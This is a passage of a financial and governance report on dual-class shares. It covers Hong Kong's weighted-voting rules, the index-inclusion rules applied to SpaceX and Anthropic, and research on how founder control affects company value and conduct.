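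More of Chapter 8A applies to MiniMax than to Alibaba, which has an exemption for older New York listings. Companies with this exemption don't have to follow most of the chapter, including the ratio cap, the reserved matters and the events that end the extra votes. At three of them, each weighted share carries between fifteen and twenty votes.

Companies from outside Greater China can also avoid most of the chapter if they have a primary listing in New York or London and then also list in Hong Kong. An American AI developer with unequal votes could therefore list in Hong Kong without changing its structure, unless the exchange refused it as an extreme case. Hong Kong's limits mainly affect Chinese founders who list their companies there first.

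### Has competition worn the safeguards down?

Competition for listings has weakened some of these limits, because when one exchange relaxes a rule, others have a reason to follow. The exchange called its 2026 exercise a competitiveness review and justified the 20:1 ratio by saying that neither Britain nor the United States has a cap. Britain had removed its 20:1 cap two years earlier, also to attract listings.

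The exchange says it set unusually strict rules in 2018 because it had few comparable regimes to learn from, and that experience has since shown the rules can be looser. Its record partly supports this. By the end of 2025 it had admitted 31 companies with weighted votes, including ten secondary listings. The 31 companies made up 1.2% of its listed companies but 14.7% of total market value. It had not disciplined any of them for breaking the special rules, and ordinary shareholders had never called a meeting at any of them.

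The lack of meetings is weaker evidence than it looks, because shareholders who expect to lose have little reason to call one. Eight years is also a short time to judge a structure whose main danger is a founder who stays too long. The companies that listed under the new ratio will have an even shorter record.

Nor is it clear that the old rules were costing Hong Kong many listings. The exchange examined 62 companies from Greater China and Southeast Asia that had listed in the United States with weighted votes since April 2018 and were large enough for an ordinary Hong Kong listing:

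- Fifteen could have met Hong Kong's existing rules on weighted votes but went to the United States anyway. They accounted for 48% of the group's market value.
- Twenty-nine had a voting structure that Hong Kong did not allow, and for 26 of them the problem was a ratio above 10:1.
- Eighteen had an acceptable structure but did not meet the size and revenue thresholds for weighted votes.

The figures imply that 11 of the last 18 would meet the new thresholds. Of the 26 whose ratio was too high, 17 had no more than twenty votes per share, but they would also need to be worth HK$40 billion at listing to use that ratio in Hong Kong. Some of these companies might have chosen Hong Kong under the new rules. But the exchange says regulation may be a minor consideration for many companies, after the price they can get, their existing investors' preferences and their plans abroad.

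Hong Kong probably could have kept its own cap without losing much business. New listings there raised HK$286 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024, and American lawmakers were pressing to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. Shanghai, Shenzhen and Singapore all still had a 10:1 cap when Hong Kong made the change.

Competition has not removed the rules on conflicted deals, independent directors, transfers and the founder's departure. These rules do more to protect shareholders than a minimum company size, the safeguard the SFC doubted in 2015. An investor in a Hong Kong company with a 20:1 ratio still has several rights that an investor in a typical American company with a 10:1 ratio lacks. Competition could weaken those rights next. The exchange has promised a second consultation, which Simmons & Simmons expects to cover companies' continuing obligations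 after they list (*HKEX Listing Framework Competitiveness Review Consultation Conclusions*, 2026).

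## Do index providers still exclude companies with unequal votes?

Most index providers don't. Among the providers of the main American and global share indexes, only FTSE Russell still has a voting requirement, and it requires only that the public hold more than 5% of a company's votes. S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped adding companies with unequal votes to the S&P 500 in 2017 but dropped the ban in 2023. When it refused in June 2026 to fast-track SpaceX into that index, its reasons did not involve Elon Musk's votes.

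### Why a place in an index matters

An index fund tries to match an index's return, so it has to hold the companies in the index roughly in proportion to their weights. Most large indexes weight a company by its free float, the part of its shares that the public can trade. When a company joins an index, the funds that track it buy the company's shares regardless of what their managers think of the price or the founder.

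FTSE Russell's *Consultation for the Russell US Equity Indexes on the timing of IPOS* (2026) gives an example in which SpaceX sells $30 billion of stock and receives a weight of 0.05% in the company's indexes of large American companies. Index funds with about $2.3 trillion follow those indexes, and they would have to buy about 3.8% of the offering. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) reports much higher estimates for Anthropic, though these cover more indexes. The bank Berenberg expected index funds to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, and the research firm Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold.

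Exclusion removes these buyers, which should lower the share price and make raising money more expensive. Suppose it cuts the price of a $100 billion company by 2%. A founder who owns 40% is $800 million poorer on paper, and a stock sale that would have raised $10 billion raises $200 million less.

The effect may be smaller. Finance researchers Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by more than 7% on average in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the 2010s. Those figures measure a brief jump on joining, not the cost of staying out for years, but the trend suggests that other investors now make up for much of the missing demand.

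### What followed Snap's listing

After Snap sold its non-voting shares in March 2017, investors who objected turned to the index providers. FTSE Russell and S&P both announced new rules by the end of July.

S&P's rule was the stricter one for new companies. It stopped adding companies with more than one class of common stock to the S&P 500 and to its indexes of medium-sized and small companies, even if the public's shares carried votes. Existing members, including Alphabet, Facebook and Berkshire Hathaway, kept their places. S&P's total-market indexes stayed open to companies with multiple share classes.

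FTSE Russell's *Minimum voting rights hurdle* (2023) instead requires a company from a developed market to have more than 5% of its votes in the hands of shareholders who are free to trade. Votes from unlisted shares count towards the total. In the document's example, a company has 100 million listed shares with one vote each, of which 65% trade freely, and 300 million unlisted shares with ten votes each. The public has 65 million of 3.1 billion votes, or 2.1%, so the company fails. Existing members had about five years to comply. Since then, FTSE Russell has tested members every year and removed those that fail.

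Five per cent is a low bar. If a founder owns a fraction *k* of a company in shares with *r* votes each, and everyone else's one-vote shares trade freely, the company passes whenever

*k* < 19 / (*r* + 19).

With ten votes per share, a founder can own up to 65.5% of the company and the company will still pass the test. A stake of 9.1% is enough for a majority of the votes, so a founder with any stake between those two figures controls a company that passes. The test mainly excludes companies that sell the public non-voting stock, as Snap did, or that sell very little stock of any kind.

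MSCI, whose indexes many global funds follow, took longer to decide. In January 2018 it proposed keeping companies with unequal votes but reducing their weights to reflect the public's share of the votes. In the meantime, it kept new ones out of its main indexes. That October it decided to leave the main indexes unchanged and publish separate ones that adjust for votes. New companies with unequal votes became eligible again in March 2019. Fund managers can choose to follow the adjusted indexes, but savers in funds that follow the main ones own these companies at full weight.

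### Why S&P gave up its ban

S&P ended its ban in April 2023 after consulting index users. The main argument for ending it was that an index meant to represent large American companies was leaving some of them out. The exemption for existing members also made the ban hard to defend, because Alphabet could stay in the S&P 500 with a class of non-voting shares while Airbnb could not join even though its shares had votes.

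S&P could have made the rule consistent by expelling existing members with unequal votes, but index funds would then have had to sell some of their largest holdings. Letting new companies of this kind join was far less disruptive. Airbnb joined in September 2023, and Palantir, whose founders hold variable-vote shares, joined a year later.

### What changed in 2026

Several index providers expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to list, so in 2026 they changed their rules on how soon a very large company could join an index and how much of its stock had to be available for public trading.

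Nasdaq cut the minimum wait to join the Nasdaq-100 from three months to 15 trading days, according to Lipschultz and Hajric's *SpaceX and other mega IPOs may wait years* (2026). Morningstar reported that Nasdaq also applies a multiplier of three to raise the weight of companies with a small free float. FTSE Russell began admitting very large companies to its American indexes after five trading days, a change it announced on 26 May in its *Market Consultation* (2026).

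The CRSP indexes, which Morningstar now owns, have had a fast track since 2011, though critics often group them with the indexes that sped up. In April, Morningstar changed the float test so that a company can join with only a small share of its stock tradable, if that stock is worth enough (Morningstar 2026). SpaceX entered the CRSP total-market index on 22 June with a weight of 0.15%. Investors have more than $2 trillion following that index, so the weight implies purchases of about $3 billion.

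S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered similar exceptions for the S&P 500 but announced on 4 June that it would not change its tests of profit, trading history or free float. A company needs 12 months of trading and a free float of at least 10%, according to Axios' *Surprise! S&P will not change its rules to get SpaceX in early*. It must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025, as CTV News reported, and planned to sell less than 5% of its shares. Analysts at Evercore ISI did not expect a profitable year until 2027, which could delay its entry until 2028.

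None of these tests concerns votes. A company with SpaceX's finances and equal votes would have to wait just as long, and SpaceX can join with Musk's supervoting shares intact once it passes the tests. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that quick entry would have forced index funds to buy about $14 billion of SpaceX's shares. The decision therefore reduced demand for the shares, but it gave Musk no reason to give up any votes. S&P also eased the float test for its total-market indexes, which made SpaceX eligible for them.

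### How SpaceX got past the 5% test

In February, FTSE Russell proposed to exempt very large companies from its requirement that the public hold at least 5% of the votes, as long as the public's shares carried some votes. It reasoned that a company selling less than 5% of its stock would probably fail this test even if every share had one vote.

The proposal did not win enough support, according to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026). Some respondents wanted the same rules for companies of every size, and some valued the voting test. FTSE Russell kept the 5% minimum but added a grace period for companies that fall short because of lock-ups, which temporarily stop existing shareholders from selling after a listing. These companies can join if the public's share of the votes should rise above 5% within 12 months of joining, as the lock-ups end.

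SpaceX needed the grace period because the shares in its $75 billion offering carried only about 0.9% of the votes. The offering came to a little over 4% of its shares, but about 44% of all its shares carry ten votes each, by Morningstar's count. In May, FTSE Russell took the preliminary view that SpaceX would pass, because its lock-ups were due to end between 180 and 366 days after the listing. Asianet Newsable reported that FTSE Russell then scheduled SpaceX to join the Russell 1000 after the close of trading on 26 June.

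Four finance officials from New York, Maryland and Illinois, whose funds hold more than $600 billion, challenged this reasoning in June. In the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026), they asked how FTSE Russell could expect a company to pass if its structure meant that the end of lock-ups alone could not bring it to the 5% threshold.

SpaceX does not seem to be such a company. Musk holds 849 million of its roughly 7.3 billion one-vote shares. The other 6.5 billion carry about 10% of the votes, so the company passes if roughly half of them trade freely by the deadline. That is plausible if most belong to employees and financial investors, but less certain if large blocks belong to insiders or other holders whose shares FTSE Russell treats as restricted. FTSE Russell published its conclusion without a calculation, so outsiders cannot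 check which holders it counted.

The officials also asked what would happen if a company missed the deadline. FTSE Russell doesn't specify this in its 2026 documents. Under the 2023 version of the test, it would remove the company at a yearly review. By then SpaceX could have a much larger weight in the index, because more of its shares would be trading, and funds that track the index would have to sell all their SpaceX shares if it were removed. FTSE Russell would probably come under pressure to extend the deadline.

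Yoshimoto and McCarthy, writing for FTSE Russell in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*, say it did not change its minimum free float or voting rights. The percentages are the same, but funds now have to buy a company up to a year before it meets them. The officials are also right that only the largest new companies get this treatment. They overstate when they write that a company could join with virtually no public votes. The grace period covers only shortfalls caused by lock-ups, so a company whose public shares never carry votes, such as Snap, still fails.

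### Where SpaceX and Anthropic stand

Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) compares the waiting periods. The table adds how each provider treats voting rights and where the two companies stood on 5 December 2026.

| Index | Shortest wait for a very large company | Test of votes | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRSP (Morningstar) US indexes | 5 trading days | None | Joined 22 June | Expected in late November |
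| MSCI main indexes | 10 trading days | None | Entry set for 29 June | Entry set for 1 December |
| Russell US indexes | 5 trading days | More than 5%, with a grace period | Entry set for 26 June, after the close | Possible after the close on 11 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | None | Joined within a month of listing | Joins 21 December |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | None since 2023 | Not before June 2027 | Not before November 2027 |

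Anthropic was due to start trading on 19 November. MSCI was due to add the company on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Nasdaq announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds tracking the index may buy roughly $6 billion of the shares, including about $4.5 billion by Invesco QQQ, according to estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). CFi.CN's *Anthropic指数纳入即将生效 机构资金或驱动反弹* (2026) reported that Anthropic will also join FTSE Russell's global indexes on 21 December.

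Anthropic could join FTSE Russell's indexes even though a single share holds 50.1% of its votes. Vanguard expected the public to hold 5% to 7% of the company's shares at first. If all the other shares carry equal votes, the public would have only 2.5% to 3.5% of the total vote, so Anthropic would need the grace period too. It would pass once slightly more than 10% of the equal-vote shares traded freely.

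### Did exclusion change what founders chose?

There is little sign that S&P's ban deterred companies from listing with unequal votes. Most of the rise in unequal votes that Ritter counted among new American listings from 2017 to 2024 came while the ban was in force. Lyft, Pinterest and Palantir all listed with unequal votes in those years. The rise makes a strong effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, because there might have been even more such listings without the ban.

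The profit test helps explain why. Many young technology companies lose money for years, so S&P would have kept them out of the S&P 500 anyway. Snap lost money in every year of the ban. Palantir did not have four quarters that added up to a profit until after the ban ended, so its voting structure never delayed its entry. Founders who hoped to keep control for decades could also expect S&P to lift the ban in that time.

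FTSE Russell's threshold probably deterred few founders, because even one with 65% of the equity can satisfy it. In February 2026 FTSE Russell wrote that its proposed waiver would not admit any company that its American indexes were then excluding. Perhaps companies had adjusted their structures to pass, since founders can meet the threshold by giving up very little.

CTV News reported that Musk pushed for indexes to include SpaceX early. Offering early inclusion in return for a sunset provision would have given an index provider some leverage, though perhaps not enough to persuade a founder with more than 80% of the votes.

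### Should index firms set governance rules?

Morningstar's index staff argue that an index should reflect what investors can buy, so governance, valuation and profit should not decide which companies it includes. Exclusion can also hurt the savers it is meant to protect, because those in index funds miss the gain if a founder-controlled company does well.

But every provider already makes choices about what belongs in its index. Yoshimoto and McCarthy acknowledge that questions about minimum votes and minimum float have no right or wrong answers. S&P leaves out companies that lose money, even very large ones. Leaving out companies that give the public no votes would depart no further from a neutral picture of the market.

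A better reason for doubt is that index firms have commercial interests. The London Stock Exchange Group owns FTSE Russell, and Nasdaq's exchange competes to list the same companies that Nasdaq adds to its index. The officials suspected that Nasdaq had changed its index rules to help its exchange, and they warned of a race to the bottom among providers. S&P's refusal shows that a provider doesn't have to join in. S&P is also in an easier position than the New York Stock Exchange was in the 1980s, because funds pay to use an index and companies don't pay to be in it. But if SpaceX's share price rises sharply while the company is outside the S&P 500, funds that track the index will fall behind their rivals and may press S&P to let it in.

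This dependence on customers gives large investors some influence. The four officials told FTSE Russell that they would keep reviewing whether to rely on its indexes. Moving a pension fund to another index is slow and expensive, but FTSE Russell would lose fees if the officials did so. At SpaceX, by contrast, Musk can defeat any protest resolution with his own votes.

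## Does founder control make a company worth more or less?

In their first years on the stock market, American dual-class companies tend to be worth more than similar single-class companies, but the advantage fades as they age. Researchers disagree about whether founder control causes the early premium, and about whether older dual-class companies end up worth less than their peers or about the same. The second question matters for any rule that would end the extra votes after seven years.

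### Value and returns

Most studies of value use Tobin's q, which compares what investors would pay for a company with the value of the assets in its accounts:

*q* = (book value of assets + market value of shares − book value of shares) / book value of assets.

A company with $100 million of assets and $40 million of debt has shares with a book value of $60 million. If investors value those shares at $260 million, *q* is (100 + 260 − 60) / 100, or 3. Supervoting shares seldom trade, so researchers usually assume they are worth the same as the public's shares. That assumption leaves out whatever control is worth to the founder personally.

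Other studies look at investors' returns over a period (dividends plus the change in share price) and usually compare them with the returns on similar stocks.

Founder control can lower a company's value without lowering its shareholders' returns, because investors pay less for shares when they expect a problem. Suppose a share in a company with equal voting rights costs $10 and rises to $11 in a year, and founder control makes an otherwise identical company worth 5% less. Its shares cost $9.50 and rise to $10.45, so investors in both companies earn 10%. Founder control changes returns only if its effect on value turns out to be larger or smaller than investors expected.

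High returns can even result from a low starting price. If investors think founder-controlled companies are riskier and want 12.5% a year instead of 10%, they will pay only $9.78, rather than $10, for a share they expect to be worth $11 in a year. According to Adams and Ferreira, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that the public's shares in American family-controlled dual-class companies returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more from 2001 to 2017 than shares in single-class companies without a controlling family. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as compensation for the risk that the family will exploit other shareholders, but skilled founders could produce the same result.

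A company's *q* can fall without its shareholders losing money. If the company's value rises from $300 million to $400 million while its assets double from $100 million to $200 million, *q* drops from 3 to 2. The useful comparison is with the *q* of similar companies of the same age.

### Older studies found a discount

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The shares earned normal returns, which suggests that prices already reflected the unequal votes. Among these companies, Tobin's *q*, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, was higher where insiders owned more of the equity and lower where they held more of the votes.

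Companies that choose unequal votes may differ from others in ways that also affect their value. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in voting structure that come from something unrelated to value. One of their instruments was whether a company was named after a person. The resulting estimates were similar in size but less certain. The link between *q* and insiders' votes was almost never statistically significant, while the link with their ownership generally still was. Adams and Ferreira doubt the method, because a company named after a person often has a founder or family involved, which can affect its value directly. If the ownership result is right, it supports making founders keep a minimum stake more than it supports capping their votes.

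Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) followed 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, including 253 with dual-class shares. Adams and Ferreira report that the dual-class companies had lower prices relative to their earnings at listing and in each of the next five years, but their later returns were not abnormally low. This fits the argument that founders pay for control by selling shares to the public at a lower price.

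Few of the companies in these studies resembled today's AI developers. Family-controlled companies and media businesses dominated the 1995–2002 list, and many dual-class listings in the 1990s were subsidiaries whose parent company kept the extra votes. The results may be a poor guide to the value of a young technology company still run by its founder.

### The premium that fades

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, addressed part of this problem by comparing dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. They found 695 companies that had listed with unequal votes between 1980 and 2019, and could match 563 of them with a single-class company. The companies in each pair were in the same industry, had listed within two years of each other, and had similar assets and profitability before listing.

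| Year-end after listing | Average *q*, dual-class | Average *q*, single-class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 2.81 | +0.39 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.22 | +0.18 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.76 | 2.06 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 1.69 | 1.97 | −0.28 |
| 9 and later | 1.72 | 1.89 | −0.17 |

The dual-class companies started at a premium of about 14%, lost it by the fifth year-end and were at a discount by the seventh. By then, fewer than half of the original companies remained in the sample.

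The timing of the discount is less clear than it looks in the table. When Cremers and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size, profits and research spending, their estimates implied a discount of only about 0.09 in years seven and eight, rising to 0.23 from year nine. They also ran three checks, using a different version of *q*, closer matches and data on insiders' ownership. In two of these, the discount appeared only from year nine.

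Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, studied 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015 and counted a company as mature from 12 years after listing. Younger dual-class companies had a *q* about 9% higher than comparable single-class companies. As companies matured, *q* fell by about 10% more at the dual-class ones, which left the two groups roughly equal. A year-by-year analysis showed that dual-class companies had a higher *q* up to age 11 and about the same *q* afterwards.

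Both studies find that the premium fades, but only Cremers and colleagues find a clear discount in their main results. If mature dual-class companies are worth as much as their peers, their shareholders have lost the premium, but ending the extra votes would not obviously make those shareholders richer. A newer version of the work, *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* by Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), uses data covering 52 years. It again weighs what founders contribute to a company against the conflicts of interest that come from separating control from ownership.

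### Why the premium might fade

One explanation is that a founder's skills matter most when a company is young. In the matched sample of Cremers and colleagues, only dual-class companies whose founder held a top job and was 49 or younger at listing had a significant premium. For the first six years, their *q* was about 0.57 higher than that of single-class companies without a founder in charge. It then fell by 1.13, more than three times the fall at dual-class companies with older founders. Elon Musk was 54 when SpaceX listed, so this finding gives no reason to expect a premium there, although an average is weak evidence about any one founder.

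Another explanation is that conflicts of interest get worse as insiders sell. Over eight years, insiders' average wedge grew from about 15 to 23 percentage points. By years seven and eight, *q* had fallen by about 0.5 more at dual-class companies where the wedge had grown than at single-class companies. Where the wedge had not grown, *q* had fallen by only about 0.2 more than at single-class companies, a difference that chance could explain. This suggests that an ownership floor could prevent some of the decline without a time limit. But insiders may also sell because they expect bad news, in which case the sales would be a symptom of the decline.

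Kim and Michaely used the price of votes to test whether the private benefits of control grow as companies mature. At 104 companies where both classes of shares traded, the premium for supervoting shares was 3.8 percentage points higher once the company was mature. Investors may pay more for votes because control has become more lucrative. But Adams and Ferreira point out that votes also become more valuable when insiders' stakes shrink, because a few extra votes are then more likely to decide the outcome.

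### The 19-point figure

Ritter's data on returns are the most favourable to dual-class technology companies. He calculates what an investor would have earned by buying at the end of a company's first day of trading and holding for three years. He then compares this with the return on an established company of similar market value and with a similar ratio of book value to market value. His figures cover companies that listed from 1980 to 2024:

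| Type of company | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Lichtenberg cited the first of these comparisons, rounded to 19 points, when Anthropic filed to go public. Outside technology, dual-class companies outperformed single-class ones by less than two points, and both groups trailed similar stocks.

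A few big winners can produce an average like this. Among 309 companies, one stock that beats its comparison by 1,000 percentage points adds 3.2 points to the average, so six such stocks would account for the whole 19 points. Ritter's table doesn't include medians or margins of error that would show whether this happened. Sonnenfeld and Tian, who defend dual-class shares, describe the record of dual-class companies as a "barbell", with great successes at one end and spectacular failures at the other. An investor who bought only a few of these companies could easily have missed the winners.

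The groups also went public at different times. About 20% of the single-class technology companies went public in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble, compared with 13% of the dual-class ones. But 18% of the dual-class companies went public in 2021, shortly before technology shares fell sharply, so timing does not obviously favour the dual-class companies.

The figure has little bearing on a seven-year limit, because all the returns come from the first three years, when the studies of *q* also find a premium. Sonnenfeld and Tian looked over a longer period, at the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades, and found that more than half had controllers who had stayed for over 20 years. All of those controllers had done better after their first ten years than during them. But choosing the ten best performers favors founders who did well over the long term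 and leaves out those whose companies declined.

### The selection problem

Adams and Ferreira judged the evidence on value inconclusive in 2008 and again in September 2026. The effect of founder control is hard to isolate, in large part because companies are not assigned a voting structure at random. Founders whose companies are in great demand can insist on control, and those companies would have been worth more anyway.

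Suppose 100 companies list, and founder control has no effect on value. Twenty are stars with a *q* of 4, and the other 80 have a *q* of 2. Investors are more willing to accept founder control at stars, so ten stars and ten ordinary companies list with it. The average *q* is then 3 for the founder-controlled companies and 2.25 for the rest, a premium of 33%. If the stars' *q* falls to 2 within ten years, the premium disappears, although founder control never affected value.

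Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found signs of this kind of bargaining in nearly 6,000 American listings from 1994 to 2019. Founder control was more common when an industry had more private capital available, which gave founders an alternative to going public. It also became more common among software and web companies after 2006, when cloud computing reduced the money they needed to grow. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021), a summary of their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that young companies with more valuable patents were more likely to have founder control.

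This simple kind of selection can explain a premium that fades to nothing, but not a discount. The discount is therefore the better evidence that founder control does harm, but the two main studies differ on that part of the life-cycle finding.

Both research teams tried to rule out selection. Cremers and colleagues found that sales in their matched sample grew at about the same rate over the first three years, by 42% a year at the dual-class companies and 40% at the others. This is evidence against the idea that the dual-class companies simply had better prospects, though investors may have expected faster growth than they got. Kim and Michaely matched companies with the same *q* at listing, and *q* still fell by 0.42 more at the dual-class companies as they matured. The dual-class companies in that comparison did end up at a discount, but the estimate is imprecise.

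Single-class companies also leave the stock market more often, so those that remain may not be typical. Kim and Michaely corrected for this and again found a larger decline at dual-class companies. These tests make it less likely that selection explains the whole pattern, but they adjust only for differences the researchers could measure.

### What happens when the votes change?

An event study measures how a company's share price moves, relative to the market, in the days around an announcement. Because it compares the same company before and after the news, it avoids comparing different companies.

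Kim and Michaely studied 88 companies that announced a switch from equal to unequal votes, mostly in the 1980s before exchanges banned such switches. Share prices rose by about 3.5% at young companies and fell by about 1.2% at mature ones. They also studied 62 unifications, in which a dual-class company converts all its shares to one vote each. Prices rose by 4.4% at mature companies and hardly moved at young ones. But Smart and colleagues found gains of 5% to 6% at 37 companies that unified within five years of listing, so the result for young companies is uncertain.

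These studies show that investors often welcome unification at older companies, but they don't show what would happen if a law required it. Founders who unify voluntarily have decided that control is no longer worth keeping. Those who refuse may be taking large private benefits, and forcing them to unify would then help other shareholders more than these figures suggest. Or they may still be good at their jobs, and removing their control would do harm.

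An announcement can also carry other news about the company. Lauterbach and Pajuste found that voluntary unifications raised *q* on average, but they suspected some controlling shareholders of using the excitement to sell their shares at inflated prices.

A change in the law avoids part of this problem because founders don't choose it. Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when they were very common. In response, share prices fell slightly at companies founded with unequal votes and rose at companies that had introduced them later, according to Adams and Ferreira's summary of Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025).

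American exchanges already ban most switches to unequal votes after listing, so the Belgian companies most like today's American ones are those whose shareholders lost slightly from the abolition of unequal votes. Those losses are some evidence against banning unequal votes at listing, but little evidence for or against a time limit.

The Belgian result has its own weaknesses. One law affects every company on the same days, so hundreds of price movements may amount to little more than one observation. Investors may also have expected the law before it passed, which would make the measured reaction too small.

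### Can unequal votes make a takeover easier?

Adams and Ferreira draw on theory that suggests founder control could make it easier for a better manager to take over, although it would seem to do the opposite. This theory includes a 2015 paper by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner.

Suppose outsiders value a company at $1 billion, but only the founder knows whether it is worth $800 million or $1.2 billion. A bidder who could run it better wants control. With equal votes, the bidder must buy about half the shares and could overpay by $100 million. A cautious bidder will offer less, and a founder who knows the company is worth $1.2 billion will refuse. If a 9.1% block of ten-vote shares is enough for control, the bidder can overpay by only about $18 million. Because the two sides have a smaller sum to disagree over, a deal that would benefit everyone is more likely.

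Most American charters would prevent this deal because they convert supervoting shares into ordinary shares when they are transferred. The bidder would buy 9.1% of the company and get at most 9.1% of the votes. To gain control, the bidder would normally have to buy the whole company in a merger, which brings back the original problem. Removing the transfer rule would make control easier to sell, but it could also let a founder sell control to someone worse. In another model that Adams and Ferreira discuss, some non-voting shares encourage good takeovers, but too many allow takeovers by bidders who reduce a company's value.

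The evidence on takeovers is mixed. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 companies that switched to unequal votes between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same proportion as among similar single-class companies. But Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, and found that buyers had acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. The 2025 sample is closer to today's technology companies, so the theory probably does not describe most of today's technology companies well.

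### How good is the case for seven years?

The evidence supports having a time limit on unequal votes more strongly than it supports setting that limit at seven years. Several methods, including comparisons of Tobin's *q* and share-price reactions to unification, suggest that the benefits of unequal votes decline as a company ages, but none shows a sudden change in the seventh year. Cremers and colleagues say that a time limit should not take effect until at least seven years after listing.

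Ending dual-class control a little later than year seven would cost shareholders little on average. The adjusted discount of 0.09 in years seven and eight is about 4% of the typical single-class *q* at that age, compared with about 12% from year nine. A ten-year limit, like those in Germany and France, fits the data about as well as a seven-year one. Kim and Michaely find that dual-class and single-class companies are valued equally from year 12, which would justify an even later limit.

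Actual time limits provide very little evidence. Among 373 companies that listed with unequal votes between 1994 and 2015, Kim and Michaely found only 17 whose time limit had already passed. Twelve of these had switched to equal votes, nine of them because of the limit. Companies that switched under a sunset provision avoided the usual fall in *q*, but they had chosen those provisions themselves, so the result may not apply to founders forced by law to accept equal votes.

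The studies also measure a company's age mainly from its listing date, which may be a poor guide to how long a founder has been in charge. Anthropic was about five years old when it went public, and SpaceX was 24. A seven-year limit would therefore end the extra votes when Anthropic was about 12 and SpaceX was 31.

A compulsory vote of the other shareholders after seven to ten years would fit this evidence better than automatic conversion. Kim and Michaely think that letting low-vote shareholders decide, for example every seven years, may be better than a fixed expiry date. Shareholders could then end founder control if it had become harmful, or keep it if the founder was still making the company more valuable.

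## Does founder control change how a company behaves?

Founder control seems to affect how a company spends money more than how long its chief executive stays. Among American dual-class companies around 2000, those whose insiders held a much larger share of the votes than of the equity made worse acquisitions and paid their chief executives more. Newer studies link unequal voting rights to more patents. There is very little research on harm to people outside the company, so arguments about it rely heavily on individual cases such as Meta.

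### Acquisitions, pay and capital spending

The most detailed study of conduct is *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, by Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009). They started from Gompers and colleagues' list of dual-class companies and divided the insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity. For example, insiders with 60% of the votes and 30% of the equity would have a ratio of 2. The average in the largest sample was 2.2.

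The table shows what happened as this ratio rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied between companies. The estimates adjust for company size, debt and other characteristics.

| Conduct | Sample, 1995 to 2003 | Change as the ratio rises |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions | 410 deals by 189 companies | Buyer's shares return 1.04 percentage points less around the announcement |
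| Chief executive's pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million more a year |
| Large increases in capital spending | 427 companies | Each extra dollar adds 27 cents less to shareholders' wealth |
| Cash | 503 companies | Each extra dollar is worth 8 cents less to shareholders |

The acquisition result involves the most money. At a company worth $1 billion, 1.04 percentage points is about $10 million on a single deal. But the average deal raised the buyer's share price by 1.4%, so even a company with a ratio one standard deviation above average tended to gain slightly.

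Companies with high ratios were also less likely to abandon a deal that investors disliked. For the quarter of deals that investors received worst, the estimated chance of withdrawal was 9.3% at companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% at those with the highest. Only 24 of the 434 deals in that test were withdrawn, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The extra $1.05 million of pay was large for the time, when half of the chief executives in the sample earned less than $1.7 million a year. The link was stronger when the chief executive belonged to the controlling group. Outside shareholders still object to pay at dual-class companies more than the official results suggest. In 2024 these companies reported average support of 92.9% for their pay packages. *How Unequal Shareholder Rights Influence Proxy Voting Outcomes and Corporate Governance* (Garcia Giner, Felleca and Cook, 2025) puts support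 among minority shareholders at 85.6%, which means their opposition was about twice the reported level.

The estimates imply that an extra dollar of capital spending raised shareholders' wealth by about 54 cents at a company with a votes-to-equity ratio of 2.2, and by nothing at a ratio of 5. Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes and 13% of the equity at Meta, a ratio of 4.7. The estimated gain falls steeply as the ratio rises, but it is an average from two decades ago, mostly from family and media businesses, so it is a poor forecast for Meta.

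All these results are correlations. Masulis and colleagues thought it unlikely that insiders who planned to enrich themselves had first sold shares and kept the votes, because the ratio hardly changed from year to year. They also adjusted for past profits, in case bad managers seek more votes, but said they could not rule out some other hidden cause.

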